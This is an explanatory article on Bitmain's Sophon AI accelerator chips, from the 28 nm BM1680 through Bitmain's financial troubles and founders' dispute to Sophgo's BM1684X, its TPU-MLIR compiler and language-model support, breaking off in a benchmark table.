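# Bitmain's Sophon AI Chips, from the BM1680 to Sophgo

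## The BM1680, a bitcoin-chip company's first AI chip (2015–2017)

Sophon (算丰) is a line of AI chips that Bitmain, a Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining hardware, launched in 2017. The line later passed to Sophgo. It became widely known outside the chip industry in October 2024, after reports that a Huawei AI processor contained a die (a single piece of silicon) matching one Sophgo had ordered in Taiwan. The United States restricted exports to Sophgo in January 2025.

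### Bitmain before Sophon

Bitcoin miners compete to guess a number. Each miner adds a trial number to a block of recent transactions and runs the result through a fixed formula, the hash function SHA-256. The first to get an output below a set threshold adds the block to bitcoin's ledger and collects new coins. In 2017 the prize was 12.5 bitcoins roughly every ten minutes, or about $50,000 at the price Quartz quoted that year. Miners earn more by making more guesses per second, and their main cost is electricity, so they moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips (GPUs) and then, around 2013, to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which contain little beyond the circuitry for one kind of task.

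Jihan Wu and Micree Zhan founded Bitmain in 2013 to make mining ASICs. Wu had worked in private equity and had put his savings into bitcoin two years earlier. Zhan, a chip designer whose start-up sold a television set-top box, finished the first mining chip in six months, and Bitmain's first machine, the Antminer S1, went on sale in November 2013. Revenue reached $277.6 million in 2016 and $2.52 billion in 2017, according to the share prospectus summarised in CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain Just Officially Filed for an IPO* (2018). The prospectus put Bitmain's share of the 2017 market at 74.5% by sales, as Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances* noted.

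Bitmain designed its chips and had them made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Bernstein Research estimated in February 2018 that Bitmain was probably one of the five largest customers for TSMC's most advanced process, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The World's Dominant Crypto-Mining Company Wants to Own AI*. The analyst Anshel Sag suggested to TechNode (2018) that Bitmain might have gone into AI partly to get a better price on TSMC's wafers.

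Wu gave a plainer reason in July 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *Bitcoin's Biggest Tech Player to Release AI Chips and Computers* reported Wu as saying that the company was "not allowed to solely rely on the success of Bitcoin", however much Wu personally wanted bitcoin to succeed. A year later Wu also gave a political reason. China had cracked down on cryptocurrency trading in 2017 and signalled that it might restrict mining, and Wu told Bloomberg Businessweek that a Chinese company had to be ready for that.

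The dates fit the commercial motive better. In the launch announcement by Bitmain (2017), Zhan said the AI work began at the end of 2015. That was well before the crackdown, and only a year after a collapse in the bitcoin price had left the company with few buyers for its machines. Wu hoped the new business would bring in as much as 40% of revenue within five years. Zhan took the name Sophon from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a sophon is a supercomputer the size of a proton.

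### Inside the chip

A neural network consists of layers, most of which multiply the incoming numbers by stored numbers, called weights, and add up the products. Training searches for good weights by running examples through the network and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times. Inference applies the finished network to new inputs, for example to find the faces in a camera picture. An AI accelerator is a chip that does this arithmetic faster or more cheaply than a general-purpose processor, and Bitmain offered the BM1680 as an accelerator for both training and inference.

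Bitmain sent the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out, in April 2017, and samples followed in June, according to WikiChip's *Sophon BM1680*. Zhan launched the chip at a Beijing conference on 8 November. TSMC made it on a 28-nanometre (nm) process. The number identifies a generation of manufacturing technology, or process node. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area and less power for each, but a higher design cost. By 2017 the 28 nm node was old and fairly cheap.

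The most detailed account of the design at launch is WikiChip Fuse's *Bitcoin giant Bitmain enters the AI market with the BM1680 neural processor* (2017). The chip has 64 identical processing units, each with its own 512 KiB of memory, for a total of 32 MiB. Weights and intermediate results are stored in up to 16 GiB of external DDR4 memory and reach the chip over four channels with a combined bandwidth of about 85 gigabytes per second. A scheduling engine controls the flow of data to the 64 units, and a small ARM microcontroller handles housekeeping. Bitmain's BMDNN Chip Link connects one BM1680 to the next at 50 gigabytes per second, so several chips can work as one.

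Bitmain said little about the inside of a processing unit. Janet Zhao, who worked in its high-performance computing group, told IEEE Spectrum that the design was "systolic", like that of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In such a design, numbers pass directly from one arithmetic cell to its neighbour in regular waves. This saves power by reducing reads from large on-chip memory, which use much more energy than multiplication.

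The chip can perform up to two trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second (2 TFLOPS at FP32). It typically draws 25 watts, and 41 at full load. Bitmain also advertised 80 billion "algorithmic operations" per second but had not defined the term, so WikiChip Fuse could not compare that figure with any other chip's.

### What the figures imply

Bitmain's launch figures do not include a clock speed, but the other figures imply one. Each unit performs 64 operations per cycle, so 64 units perform 4,096. To reach two trillion operations per second, the chip would have to run at about 488 MHz. If each "operation" is a multiplication plus an addition, which chip makers usually count as two, the clock speed is half that, 244 MHz. Both speeds are well below the 700 MHz of Google's TPU.

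Memory bandwidth sets a tighter limit. The chip can perform 2 trillion operations per second but fetch only 85 billion bytes, so it has to perform about 23 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. In a fully connected layer, where every input has its own weight for every output, a single example uses each four-byte FP32 weight for only one multiplication and one addition. That is half an operation per byte, which would limit the BM1680 to about 43 billion operations per second, 2% of its peak.

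The usual remedy is to process examples in batches, so that each weight, once loaded, is used for the whole batch. On these figures, the BM1680 needs a batch of about 47 to reach its peak speed. Large batches add delay, because the first examples to arrive must wait for the last. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) described a Google service that had to answer within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit on an Nvidia K80, a GPU with a peak speed not far above the BM1680's, Google's engineers had to cut the batch to 16. With a batch of 16, the BM1680 would run at about a third of its peak speed.

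Weights kept in the chip's own 32 MiB of memory avoid this limit, but that memory holds only 8.4 million FP32 weights, even if it stores nothing else. The Google networks that Jouppi and colleagues studied had between 5 million and 100 million weights. Recurrent layers, which were then common in speech and translation, have the same limit as fully connected ones.

Convolutional layers, the main tool for image recognition at the time, are hardly affected. A convolution slides a small filter across the picture and uses the same few weights at every position. On a grid of 56 by 56 positions, each weight is used in 3,136 multiplications per image, far more than is needed to keep the chip busy. The BM1680 was therefore much better suited to pictures than to text or speech, and Bitmain's first complete system was a machine for analysing video.

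### Two cards and a server

Few customers can use a bare chip, so Bitmain sold the BM1680 on plug-in cards. The SC1 had one chip and 16 GiB of memory, and drew 85 watts. It cost $589, according to DV Hardware's *Bitmain reveals Sophon BM1680 neural processor for the machine learning market* (2017). The SC1+ had two chips and 32 GiB of memory, and delivered 4 TFLOPS at 150 watts. On both cards, an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture, distributed data from the host computer to the BM1680s. The BM1680 used at most 41 of the SC1's 85 watts, and the memory, FPGA and other parts of the card used the rest.

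The SS1 server held a four-core Intel processor and two SC1+ cards, which together had four BM1680s and provided 8 TFLOPS. It was rated at 800 watts. Bitmain shipped it with Ubuntu Linux, its own software libraries and sample programs for detecting and recognising objects, and told buyers that face detection and video analysis would work out of the box. WikiChip pointed out that many more chips could in theory be chained together. Heat, power and the link to the host computer limited the number in practice, and the 2017 cards held at most two.

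### Against Nvidia and Google

In its announcement, Bitmain promised "superior performance and optimized costs" compared with GPUs, but it named no GPU and gave no benchmark results. The company said it had trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet, standard image networks at the time, but not how long the training took.

The obvious rival was the Tesla V100, Nvidia's top data-centre GPU. Its speed, memory and power figures below come from the July 2017 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2017), and its process node comes from an August white paper (NVIDIA, 2017). The K80 and TPU figures come from Jouppi and colleagues.

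| | Process | Peak at FP32 | Peak at lower precision | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophon SC1 card (one BM1680) | 28 nm | 2 TFLOPS | none listed | 85 GB/s | 85 W |
| Nvidia V100, PCIe card | 12 nm | 14 TFLOPS | 112 TFLOPS (mixed 16- and 32-bit) | 900 GB/s | 250 W |
| Nvidia K80, one of two dies | 28 nm | 2.8 TFLOPS | none listed | 160 GB/s | 150 W |
| Google TPU, first generation | 28 nm | none | 92 TOPS (INT8) | 34 GB/s | 75 W |

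The claim fails against the V100 on performance. In the same FP32 format, the Nvidia card is seven times as fast as an SC1 and does more than twice as much work per watt. Part of that lead comes from the V100's newer manufacturing process, so the K80, which is made on 28 nm like the BM1680, is a fairer test of the design. The SC1 performs 24 billion operations per second per watt. The K80 performs about 19 billion as Google ran it, without the Boost mode that raises its clock speed, and 29 billion with Boost on. Bitmain's chip, built for neural networks, was thus about as energy-efficient as a general-purpose GPU that Google already had in its data centres in 2015.

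The SC1's possible advantage over the V100 was its purchase price. Seven SC1 cards match one V100 at FP32 and cost $4,123 in total, so they are cheaper if a V100 costs more than that. Bloomberg Businessweek described the SC1 as much cheaper than high-end graphics cards. But seven cards draw 595 watts, compared with the V100's 250, and the saving disappears if the customer can use the V100's Tensor Cores, circuits that combine 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Matching the Tensor Cores would take 56 SC1 cards, which would cost about $33,000 and draw nearly 4.8 kilowatts.

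Google's TPU is harder to compare because it uses INT8, while the BM1680 uses FP32. An FP32 number has 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits over a very wide range, whereas an INT8 number can take only 256 values. Training needs the finer format because each step changes a weight by a tiny amount. If INT8 covers the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so a change of 0.0001 rounds to zero.

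Inference doesn't change the weights, and most trained networks tolerate rounding to 8 bits. Jouppi and colleagues cite figures that put an 8-bit integer multiplication at a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and an FP32 multiplication needs even more. The TPU peaks at 92 trillion INT8 operations per second (92 TOPS), 46 times the BM1680's peak, on the same process node and with slightly less on-chip memory. The choice of format explains much of the difference. In layers limited by memory bandwidth, the gap nearly closes, because the TPU can fetch 34 billion one-byte weights per second and the BM1680 about 21 billion four-byte ones.

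The first TPU could not train networks, so the BM1680 had a wider range of uses, but that advantage was disappearing by the time the BM1680 launched. Google had announced a second TPU for both training and inference, and the V100's Tensor Cores had shown that training no longer needed FP32 throughout. The BM1680 supported only FP32, so it used hardware for precision that inference customers did not need, and it was too slow to interest many customers who wanted to train networks.

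### From hashing to neural networks

Bitmain's managers thought mining had prepared them for this market. Wang Jun, who ran the AI programme under Zhan, told Quartz that deep learning was moving from processors to GPUs to ASICs, as bitcoin mining had, and that nobody made better bitcoin ASICs than Bitmain. Michael Bedford Taylor, a University of Washington professor who has studied mining hardware, thought the company could succeed because mining had taught it system design and how to keep data-centre costs down. Peddie, in *Bitmain's AI chips are real—and radioactive*, goes further, claiming that the architecture of a mining chip "maps directly" onto inference on small devices.

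That last claim is too strong, at least for the BM1680. A mining core takes in a few dozen bytes, repeats one fixed calculation on them billions of times and outputs a result only when it finds a winning answer. It needs no external memory and very little software. In the BM1680, by contrast, memory limits how much of the arithmetic capacity is usable, and somebody has to write the software that divides each new network among its 64 units. Bitmain did bring experience from mining in packing a chip with identical cores, supplying power and cooling, building whole machines cheaply, and working with TSMC.

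Bitmain had to build its AI software from almost nothing. Feldman (2017), in *Machine Learning Pulls Processor Architectures onto New Path*, wrote that Nvidia's libraries and developer tools were perhaps more important to its dominance than the speed of its chips. Karl Freund of Moor Insights & Strategy told TechNode that ASICs can cost $50 million to $100 million to develop, and that their designers must fix the logic early while AI researchers keep changing the algorithms. Bitcoin miners did not have to deal with changing algorithms, since SHA-256 stays the same.

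Bitmain first aimed the chip at Chinese internet companies. It held talks with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent throughout the chip's development, and Zhao said they worried about the price, power consumption and supply of GPUs. Bitmain's own industry was partly responsible for the shortage, as Electronic Design reported at the time that cryptocurrency miners had been buying up shops' stocks of graphics cards. By March 2018 Sophon had about 100 customers, most of them internet companies or in public security. Allen Tang, a Bitmain product marketer, told TechNode that the line would concentrate on video analysis.

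## Later Sophon chips and the job cuts at Bitmain (2018–2020)

Bitmain released the BM1682 and BM1880 Sophon chips in 2018 and the BM1684 in 2019. It also planned a BM1686. Bitmain funded all of this work from its mining business. It began cutting staff in December 2018, after mining profits had collapsed. It made more cuts in January 2020, mainly in the AI division.

### What Bitmain planned and what it released

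WikiChip's *Sophon*, a widely used reference table, lists released and planned chips together, with a launch date for each. It gives September 2018 for the BM1684 and June 2019 for the BM1686. Both dates come from a 2018 roadmap, and WikiChip's *Sophon BM1684* marks its figures as preliminary. The company history in Sophgo's *Company Information* puts the BM1684 in 2019 and does not list the BM1686.

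The release years in the table below are from Sophgo. The BM1684's speeds are from CNX Software's *SOPHON BM1684/BM1684X Edge AI computer delivers up to 32 TOPS* (2023), and the other figures are from WikiChip and Peddie.

| Chip | Released | Process | Peak at INT8 | Peak at FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM1682 | 2018 (March) | 28 nm | none listed | 3 TFLOPS |
| BM1880 | 2018 (October) | 28 nm | 1 TOPS, or 2 with Winograd | none listed |
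| BM1684 | 2019 | 12 nm | 17.6 TOPS, or 35.2 with Winograd | 2.2 TFLOPS |
| BM1686 | no release listed (planned for June 2019) | 12 nm | none listed | 9 TFLOPS (planned) |

The BM1682 went into mass production in March 2018, according to an interview with Tang Weiwei, Bitmain's director of product strategy, quoted by BlockTempo. At the BM1680's launch, WikiChip Fuse had expected the second generation to move to a 12 nm process, but the BM1682 stayed on 28 nm. Its peak of 3 TFLOPS is only 50% higher than the BM1680's. Yet the profile of Bitmain in a November press release from Linaro (2018), an engineering group that develops open-source software for ARM chips, describes the second generation as having "five times the performance". Both figures could be right if the BM1682 used its arithmetic units much more fully than the BM1680, whose units were often idle while data loaded from memory,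 but Bitmain published no benchmark with the claim.

Bitmain's SA3 server held 18 BM1682 chips in three groups of six, according to Electronics-Lab. That adds up to 54 TFLOPS, compared with 8 for the SS1 server of 2017.

Tang promised the third-generation chip for the last quarter of 2018, with a speed of 6 trillion operations per second at 30 watts. In October, the TechNode article *“矿机”起家比特大陆再发AI终端芯片 聚焦安防* (Zhao, 2018) reported that Bitmain still expected to release it by the end of the year. The BM1684 came out in 2019 as a different kind of chip from the one Tang had described.

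### From training to inference

Sophgo's product page for the BM1684 says the chip is six times as fast as the previous generation. That ratio appears only if the two chips use different number formats, because the BM1684's 17.6 TOPS at INT8 is about six times the BM1682's 3 TFLOPS at FP32. At FP32, the BM1684 is about a quarter slower than the BM1682, barely faster than the BM1680, and well short of the 6 TFLOPS on the roadmap.

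Bitmain had therefore given up most of the planned FP32 speed and built a chip for 8-bit arithmetic. Tang had also promised support for 16-bit floating-point numbers, which Nvidia's Tensor Cores used to speed up training, but Sophgo lists only INT8 and FP32. WikiChip's roadmap entry describes a chip for both training and inference, but Sophgo calls the finished product an "edge computing" processor and offers software for running trained networks on it. Edge computing means processing data in or near the device that collects it, such as a camera, instead of in a distant data centre.

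The change made commercial sense because the BM1680 had been a poor fit for both training and inference customers. It also eased the older chip's memory bottleneck, since the same connection can deliver four times as many INT8 weights per second as FP32 weights.

Customers usually train a network in floating point and then convert it to INT8, a step called quantisation. For each layer, the software finds the largest weight and chooses a scale that maps it to 127, the largest INT8 value. It divides every weight by that scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the largest weight is 0.5, the scale is about 0.0039, so a weight of 0.3 becomes 76, which represents 0.299. The numbers that pass between layers need scales too, and the software usually estimates them by running sample inputs through the network. Bitmain supplied quantisation tools and a compiler with the BM1880.

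Published speeds for the same chip sometimes differ by a factor of two. Linaro's release lists the BM1880 at 1 TOPS, while WikiChip's *Sophon BM1880* lists it at 2. Peddie lists both, the higher one with Winograd convolution, a way of computing small convolutions with fewer multiplications. With the ordinary method, a 3-by-3 filter needs nine multiplications for each output, or 36 for a 2-by-2 block of outputs. The Winograd method first adds and subtracts some of the inputs, and then needs only 16 multiplications for the same block. The higher figure counts the operations that the ordinary method would have needed, although the arithmetic units run no faster. It applies only to layers with suitable filters, so the lower figure is the right one for fully connected layers.

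### Cameras and small devices

Bitmain launched the BM1880, its first chip for edge devices, on 17 October 2018. It typically draws 2.5 watts, a tenth of what the BM1680 draws. Its speed of 1 TOPS works out to 400 billion operations per second per watt, five times the BM1680's figure on the same 28 nm process. Much of the gain must come from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic.

The BM1880 includes two ARM processor cores that can run Linux, so a door lock or camera built around it needs no separate computer. Linaro said it could recognise faces in real time without an internet connection. Bitmain joined the steering committee of 96Boards, Linaro's programme for standard low-cost development boards, and sold a BM1880 board for $129. It also offered the chip on a USB stick and as a small module, both of which had to be plugged into a PC. Peddie found that the chip had only limited commercial use.

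The BM1684 was aimed at sites with many cameras. It combines 1,024 arithmetic units with eight ARM cores and a video decoder that can handle 32 high-definition streams at once. Cameras send compressed video, which must be decoded before a neural network can process it. One uncompressed colour stream at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames per second is about 187 megabytes per second, and 32 streams are about 6 gigabytes per second. Because the decoder is on the chip, the chip only has to receive the much smaller compressed streams.

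Sophgo rates the chip for analysing 16 video streams, half the number it can decode. If it examines every frame of all 16 at 30 frames per second, it can perform at most 37 billion INT8 operations per frame. One pass through ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, takes about 8 billion on a small image, so the chip could run a larger network or several tasks per frame. Many systems also skip frames, because a person usually stays in view for more than one.

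Surveillance was the first market for many Chinese AI chip companies, as BlockTempo pointed out, and success there depended on sales channels as well as the chip. Alongside the BM1880, Bitmain launched a server and a terminal for 3D face recognition. Sophgo's website describes uses in traffic enforcement, prisons, recognising people by their gait, and detecting objects thrown from tall buildings, but does not name the customers. One documented buyer of the BM1684 is Firefly, a hardware maker whose small video-analysis computers containing the chip were on sale in 2023.

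### The business that paid for it

On 26 September 2018 Bitmain applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. A month earlier, investors had valued the company at $14.4 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Top Crypto Mining-Equipment Maker Gears Up for IPO* (2018). The Taipei Times (2018) reported that the share sale might raise up to $3 billion. In the application, Bitmain called itself a "strong contender in the AI chip industry" and planned to focus on the "commercial application" of AI, CryptoGlobe (2018) reported. It intended to spend the proceeds on research and expanding production.

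Bitmain's accounts showed that AI contributed little revenue. Total revenue was $2.8 billion in the first half of 2018, more than the $2.5 billion for all of 2017. Mining hardware made up 94.3% of the half-year figure, according to Breaker's *5 Key Takeaways From Bitmain’s IPO Application* (2018). Everything else, including AI chips, mining pools and the coins Bitmain mined for itself, brought in about $160 million. *Bitmain Files For IPO, Publishes Profits, Business Structure* (Zachary, 2023) gives a breakdown from the application in which four mining businesses account for nearly all the revenue and there is no line for AI.

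Bitmain was becoming more dependent on mining. Hardware had made up 79% of its revenue in 2015, according to *Bitmain By the Numbers* (Floyd, 2018). At 2017 revenue, Wu's 40% target for AI would have meant AI sales of about $1 billion a year, or 1.7 million SC1 cards at their launch price.

Even so, 840 of the 2,594 people Bitmain employed in the first half of 2018 worked in research, according to CoinDesk (2018). Their salaries depended on mining, which was already in trouble. The price of bitcoin had fallen from a record $19,343 in December 2017 to about $6,450 on the day after the filing. Bitmain had ordered large numbers of chips early in 2018 because it expected demand to keep growing, and it could not sell all its mining machines.

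BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain’s IPO (Part 2)* (2018) put the loss for the second quarter at $395 million. BitMEX Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, subtracted the first quarter's profit, taken from leaked investor presentations, from the half-year profit of $742 million in the application. The estimate assumes that both documents measured profit in the same way. Floyd took a higher half-year profit, $952 million, from the same application, which would reduce the loss to about $185 million. Both figures imply that Bitmain went from a very large profit in the first quarter to a loss in the second.

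Bitmain also wrote off $493 million on stock and prepayments to suppliers between the start of 2017 and June 2018. BitMEX Research blamed a series of failed mining chips, while Bitmain said falling cryptocurrency prices had pushed the expected selling price of some machines below their cost. The sum would have paid for roughly five to ten new AI chips at Karl Freund's estimated development costs. The company's financial trouble came from mining, although the AI programme later suffered much of the damage.

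Bitmain's Hong Kong IPO application lapsed on 26 March 2019, six months after the company filed it. In a statement that day, Bitmain described the cryptocurrency industry as "relatively young" and still "proving its value", according to The Star's *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse* (2019). Unlock Blockchain reported that at about the same time the company had announced a restructuring to its staff that included a new post for Wang Haichao.

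### The first job cuts, from December 2018

The first job cuts began while the application was still pending and continued into 2019. Bitmain confirmed that it was reducing its staff but gave no number. Unconfirmed accounts from employees and the press put the cuts at half the workforce. Half of the mid-2018 staff was about 1,300 people, far more than worked in research, so cuts on that scale would have reached well beyond AI.

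Bitmain also closed its office in Israel, which had worked on software for Sophon. According to press reports, it reorganised its AI projects as well. The loss of the Israeli team mattered because Bitmain had little earlier AI software to rely on. But the company continued the line and released the BM1684 later in 2019.

### The founders' dispute and the cuts of January 2020

At a closed board meeting in October 2019, Wu removed Zhan from all his positions. Zhan, who had taken 36% of the company at its founding to Wu's 20%, went to court to recover control. He had led Bitmain's chip development, including Sophon, so the AI division lost its main backer in the company's leadership.

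The second round of cuts began about three months later, in January 2020. Bitmain attributed them to the coming "halving". Bitcoin's software halves the reward for adding a block roughly every four years, and in May 2020 the reward was due to fall from 12.5 bitcoins to 6.25. If the price and the competition stay the same, a miner that spends 60% of its income on electricity immediately goes from a profit to a loss. Such miners switch off their machines and stop buying new ones, unless a more efficient model would let them carry on. Mining-hardware manufacturers therefore had reason to save money before the halving. Press reports added that the AI business had performed poorly, which would explain why the cuts were concentrated there.

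Zhan and a former employee disputed this. They said Bitmain could afford its payroll and had made the cuts to remove opponents of the new management.

Either a wish to save money or a wish to remove Zhan's supporters could explain why Bitmain cut the AI division, which earned little and had grown up under Zhan. The timing is also inconclusive, because the halving was predictable years in advance and the cuts came soon after Zhan's removal. Bitmain's accounts could show whether it could afford its staff, but the ones in the listing application stopped at June 2018.

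## How the Sophon line passed to Sophgo, and what Sophgo built

Zhan founded the chip designer Sophgo (算能) in 2019, while still at Bitmain. Sophgo took over the Sophon line in 2021, after Zhan regained control of Bitmain. It has since released general-purpose server processors and AI accelerators for cameras, video-analysis computers and large language models.

### From Bitmain to Sophgo

Asia Times dates Sophgo's founding to April 2019, a few weeks after Bitmain's Hong Kong application lapsed and six months before Wu removed Zhan. Zhan was presenting the BM1684 at a conference in Shenzhen at the time of his removal, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain, Co-Founder Deny Involvement in Reported US Probe on Huawei* (2024). The article traces the founders' quarrel partly to the AI chips. Zhan wanted Bitmain to diversify, while Wu wanted it to make only bitcoin ASICs. Wu had spoken up for the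 AI business in 2017 and 2018, so if this account is right, he later changed his mind.

The founders settled in January 2021. Wu announced the terms in an encrypted letter, which The Block decoded in *Jihan Wu writes in coded letter that he's officially stepping down* (2021). Zhan paid $600 million, $400 million of it lent by Bitmain, for almost half of the Bitmain shares held by Wu and other founding shareholders. Wu resigned as chairman and chief executive. The Block calculated that the deal valued Bitmain at about $4 billion, less than a third of its 2018 valuation. Bitmain also spun off Bitdeer, with its mining farms in the United States and Norway, as a company chaired by Wu.

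The terms The Block reported did not cover Sophon. But according to Sophgo's company history, Sophon merged into Sophgo in the same year, and TheEnergyMag reported that Bitmain had not directly developed AI chips since the settlement. Zhan, who founded Sophgo, was by then also chairman of Bitmain, so he had an interest on both sides of the transfer.

eeNews Europe's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain related AI developer after Huawei find* describes Sophgo as "formed in 2020 as a spin-off from Bitmain". The date conflicts with Sophgo's own history, and "spin-off" is misleading too. In a spin-off, a company turns one of its own divisions into a new company, as Bitmain did with Bitdeer. Sophgo had already existed for about two years when it absorbed Sophon, and the reports name Zhan, not Bitmain, as its founder. The term fits the chips better than the company. Li, in *Unveiling Sophgo*, a commentary for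 DIGITIMES Asia, describes Sophgo's BM series as derived from Bitmain.

Zhan owns a large minority stake in Sophgo. TheEnergyMag reported in October 2024 that he indirectly held about 22%, citing The Information, which had found the figure in a Chinese company database. A Reuters report, published by The Standard as *US plans to blacklist company that ordered TSMC chip*, put the stake at 23%, held through Beihaishan Beside Investment Partnership, which Zhan wholly owns. Reuters did not name the other shareholders. Sophgo lists an "A round" of financing in 2021 and an "A+ round" in 2022, but gives no amounts or investors.

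There is less evidence about what else Sophgo received with the brand. Sophgo says that more than 70% of its staff work in research and development, but its company history does not give the number who came from Bitmain, the price of the merger or the patents it covered. Sophgo kept selling the BM1684, so it presumably bought or licensed the design. The two companies also remained connected. Some Sophgo subsidiaries shared domain registries and email contacts with Bitmain, and in 2023 Sophgo wrote to the US Federal Communications Commission from a Bitmain address.

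### The BM1684X

Sophgo released the BM1684X in 2022. Sophgo's *Quick Start*, a guide for programmers, lists the chip as the company's fourth-generation tensor processor, a count that includes the chips Bitmain released. The BM1684X can run as a small standalone computer, with Linux on its eight ARM cores, or as an accelerator card in a larger machine.

Its predecessor, the BM1684, has 64 identical groups of 16 arithmetic units, which work in parallel. In a layer with 64 filters, for example, each group can handle one filter, so that all the groups follow the same instructions on different data. A separate circuit copies the data from external DDR memory into the chip's local memory, and later copies the results back.

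CNX Software gives the lane layout only for the BM1684, but the BM1684X's peak figures suggest a similar design. Its FP32 peak of 2 TFLOPS matches 1,024 units each doing one multiplication and one addition per cycle at just under 1 GHz. To reach its INT8 peak of 32 TOPS, each unit would then need to do 16 multiplications and 16 additions per cycle, twice as many as the BM1684's figures imply.

The main addition in the BM1684X is 16-bit arithmetic, at 16 TFLOPS. The chip supports FP16, which keeps about three significant digits but cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and BF16, which has nearly the same range as FP32 but keeps only two or three digits. Some networks lose too much accuracy in INT8. On the BM1684 they had to run in FP32, at an eighth of the chip's INT8 peak, but on the BM1684X they can run in a 16-bit format at half the INT8 peak.

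The BM1684X can decode and analyse 32 high-definition video streams at 25 frames per second, while Sophgo rated the BM1684 for analysing 16. At 800 frames per second in total, the new chip has at most 40 billion INT8 operations for each frame, slightly more than the BM1684 had with half as many streams. The BM1684X can also recompress up to 12 streams for storage or transmission. Reuters found tenders in which Chinese police stations had bought Sophgo and Bitmain AI chips to upgrade their surveillance, and state-run universities had bought them to build AI tools.

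All these peak figures come from Sophgo. The company also published charts comparing its chips with rivals on standard image networks, but it identified the rivals only by letters such as "N" and "H", and CNX Software found the results of little use. *CFIS-YOLO* (2025) describes a network for finding defects in wood, which outside researchers developed and ran on a BM1684X. The paper lists the device's power consumption as 20 watts.

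### From a trained network to chip instructions

A program such as PyTorch saves a trained network in a form that the chip cannot run, so a compiler has to translate it into the chip's instructions. Sophgo's compiler is open source, and *TPU-MLIR* (2022), by Sophgo engineers Hu, Lu and colleagues, explains how it works. The compiler uses MLIR, a framework for rewriting a program step by step in several "dialects", or sets of operations. Sophgo's TOP dialect describes a network without reference to any chip, and its TPU dialect describes the network for one particular chip.

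One example in the paper is a single convolutional layer. Its input is a 100-by-100 picture with 16 numbers, or channels, at each position. The layer applies 32 filters, each covering a 3-by-3 area, to produce 32 channels of the same size, which takes about 46 million multiplications.

The customer first converts the network to ONNX, an open format for exchanging networks between programs. A script then translates it into TOP and puts the weights in a separate file. The compiler simplifies the result where it can. For example, many convolutions are followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the compiler merges the two into one operation. It can also check the import by running the TOP version and comparing its output with the original network's.

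The compiler then converts the model to INT8. It first calibrates the conversion, using a few sample inputs to set the scales for the numbers passed between layers. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, those numbers run from −4.178 to 4.493, and the compiler sets a threshold of 4.30. It maps 4.30 and anything above it to 127, so neighbouring INT8 values represent numbers about 0.034 apart.

Cutting off the largest numbers adds some error to them but makes the steps finer for all the others. The gain is small in this example, but if one sample had produced a stray value of 40, a range wide enough to include it would have made every step about nine times coarser.

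A range centred on zero is wasteful after a ReLU, because no number is negative and half the INT8 values go unused. The compiler's asymmetric mode deals with this by adding an offset, the zero point:

stored value = round(original value ÷ scale + zero point)

For numbers between 0 and 4.30, a zero point of −128 makes all 256 values available and halves the size of each step.

The compiler then replaces each TOP operation with its TPU counterpart for the chosen chip. An INT8 convolution adds up many products, and the sum is far too large for 8 bits, so the chip has to scale it down using only integers. It multiplies the sum by an integer, then shifts the result to the right, which divides it by a power of two. For example, it can scale a sum by about 0.003 by multiplying by 197 and dividing by 65,536.

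Next, the compiler has to fit the work into local memory. If the example layer is in the middle of an INT8 network, its input takes up 160,000 bytes, its output 320,000 and its weights about 4,600. The total is nearly twice the 256 KB that Hu and colleagues give as an example of on-chip memory, without tying it to a particular chip. The compiler can therefore cut the picture into an upper and a lower half. Each half produces 50 rows of output and needs 51 rows of input, because a 3-by-3 filter also covers the row next to the cut. With the weights, each half takes up about 246,000 bytes, which just fits.

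The compiler does this for groups of consecutive layers. Each slice of the picture goes through every layer in the group before the chip writes anything back to DDR, so the chip doesn't have to write to and read from external memory between layers. However, it has to repeat some work. With two 3-by-3 layers in a group, each half needs 52 rows of input, and the chip computes twice the first layer's rows that are next to the cut. Larger groups reduce memory traffic further but repeat more arithmetic.

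Finally, the compiler assigns DDR addresses to the data that has to leave the chip. For each operation, it calls a chip-specific routine that generates the commands, and it collects these commands in one file.

Hu and colleagues also compare the TPU version's output with the TOP version's. For INT8, they expect a cosine similarity above 0.9, a threshold they chose from experience. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two outputs are exactly proportional. The comparison can catch a faulty translation, but the threshold allows an angle of up to 26 degrees between the outputs, which is too loose to show that a network still works well. A customer still has to measure the converted network's accuracy on real data.

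### Language models on a video chip

Sophgo designed the BM1684X before chatbots became popular, and the compiler described in 2022 worked best when the size of every input was known in advance. A language model's input grows as it generates text, because it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model stores some intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache.

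*An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models* (Hu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes Sophgo's solution. The compiler makes three versions of each layer, normally with fixed input sizes. The first processes many tokens of a new prompt at once, the second does the same when a cache already exists from earlier in the conversation, and the third processes a single new token. If the prompt versions accept 8,000 tokens, the chip can process an 80,000-token prompt by running the first version once and the second nine times.

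The Sophgo team tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight language models from Alibaba. They stored the weights in 4 bits and did the arithmetic in BF16. The chip has to read every weight once for each new token, so its memory bandwidth of 64 gigabytes per second limits how fast it can generate tokens. The table lists that limit beside the measured speed.

| Model | Size of weights | Ceiling from memory bandwidth | Measured speed |
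|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.67 GB | 38 tokens per second | 30.0 tokens per second |
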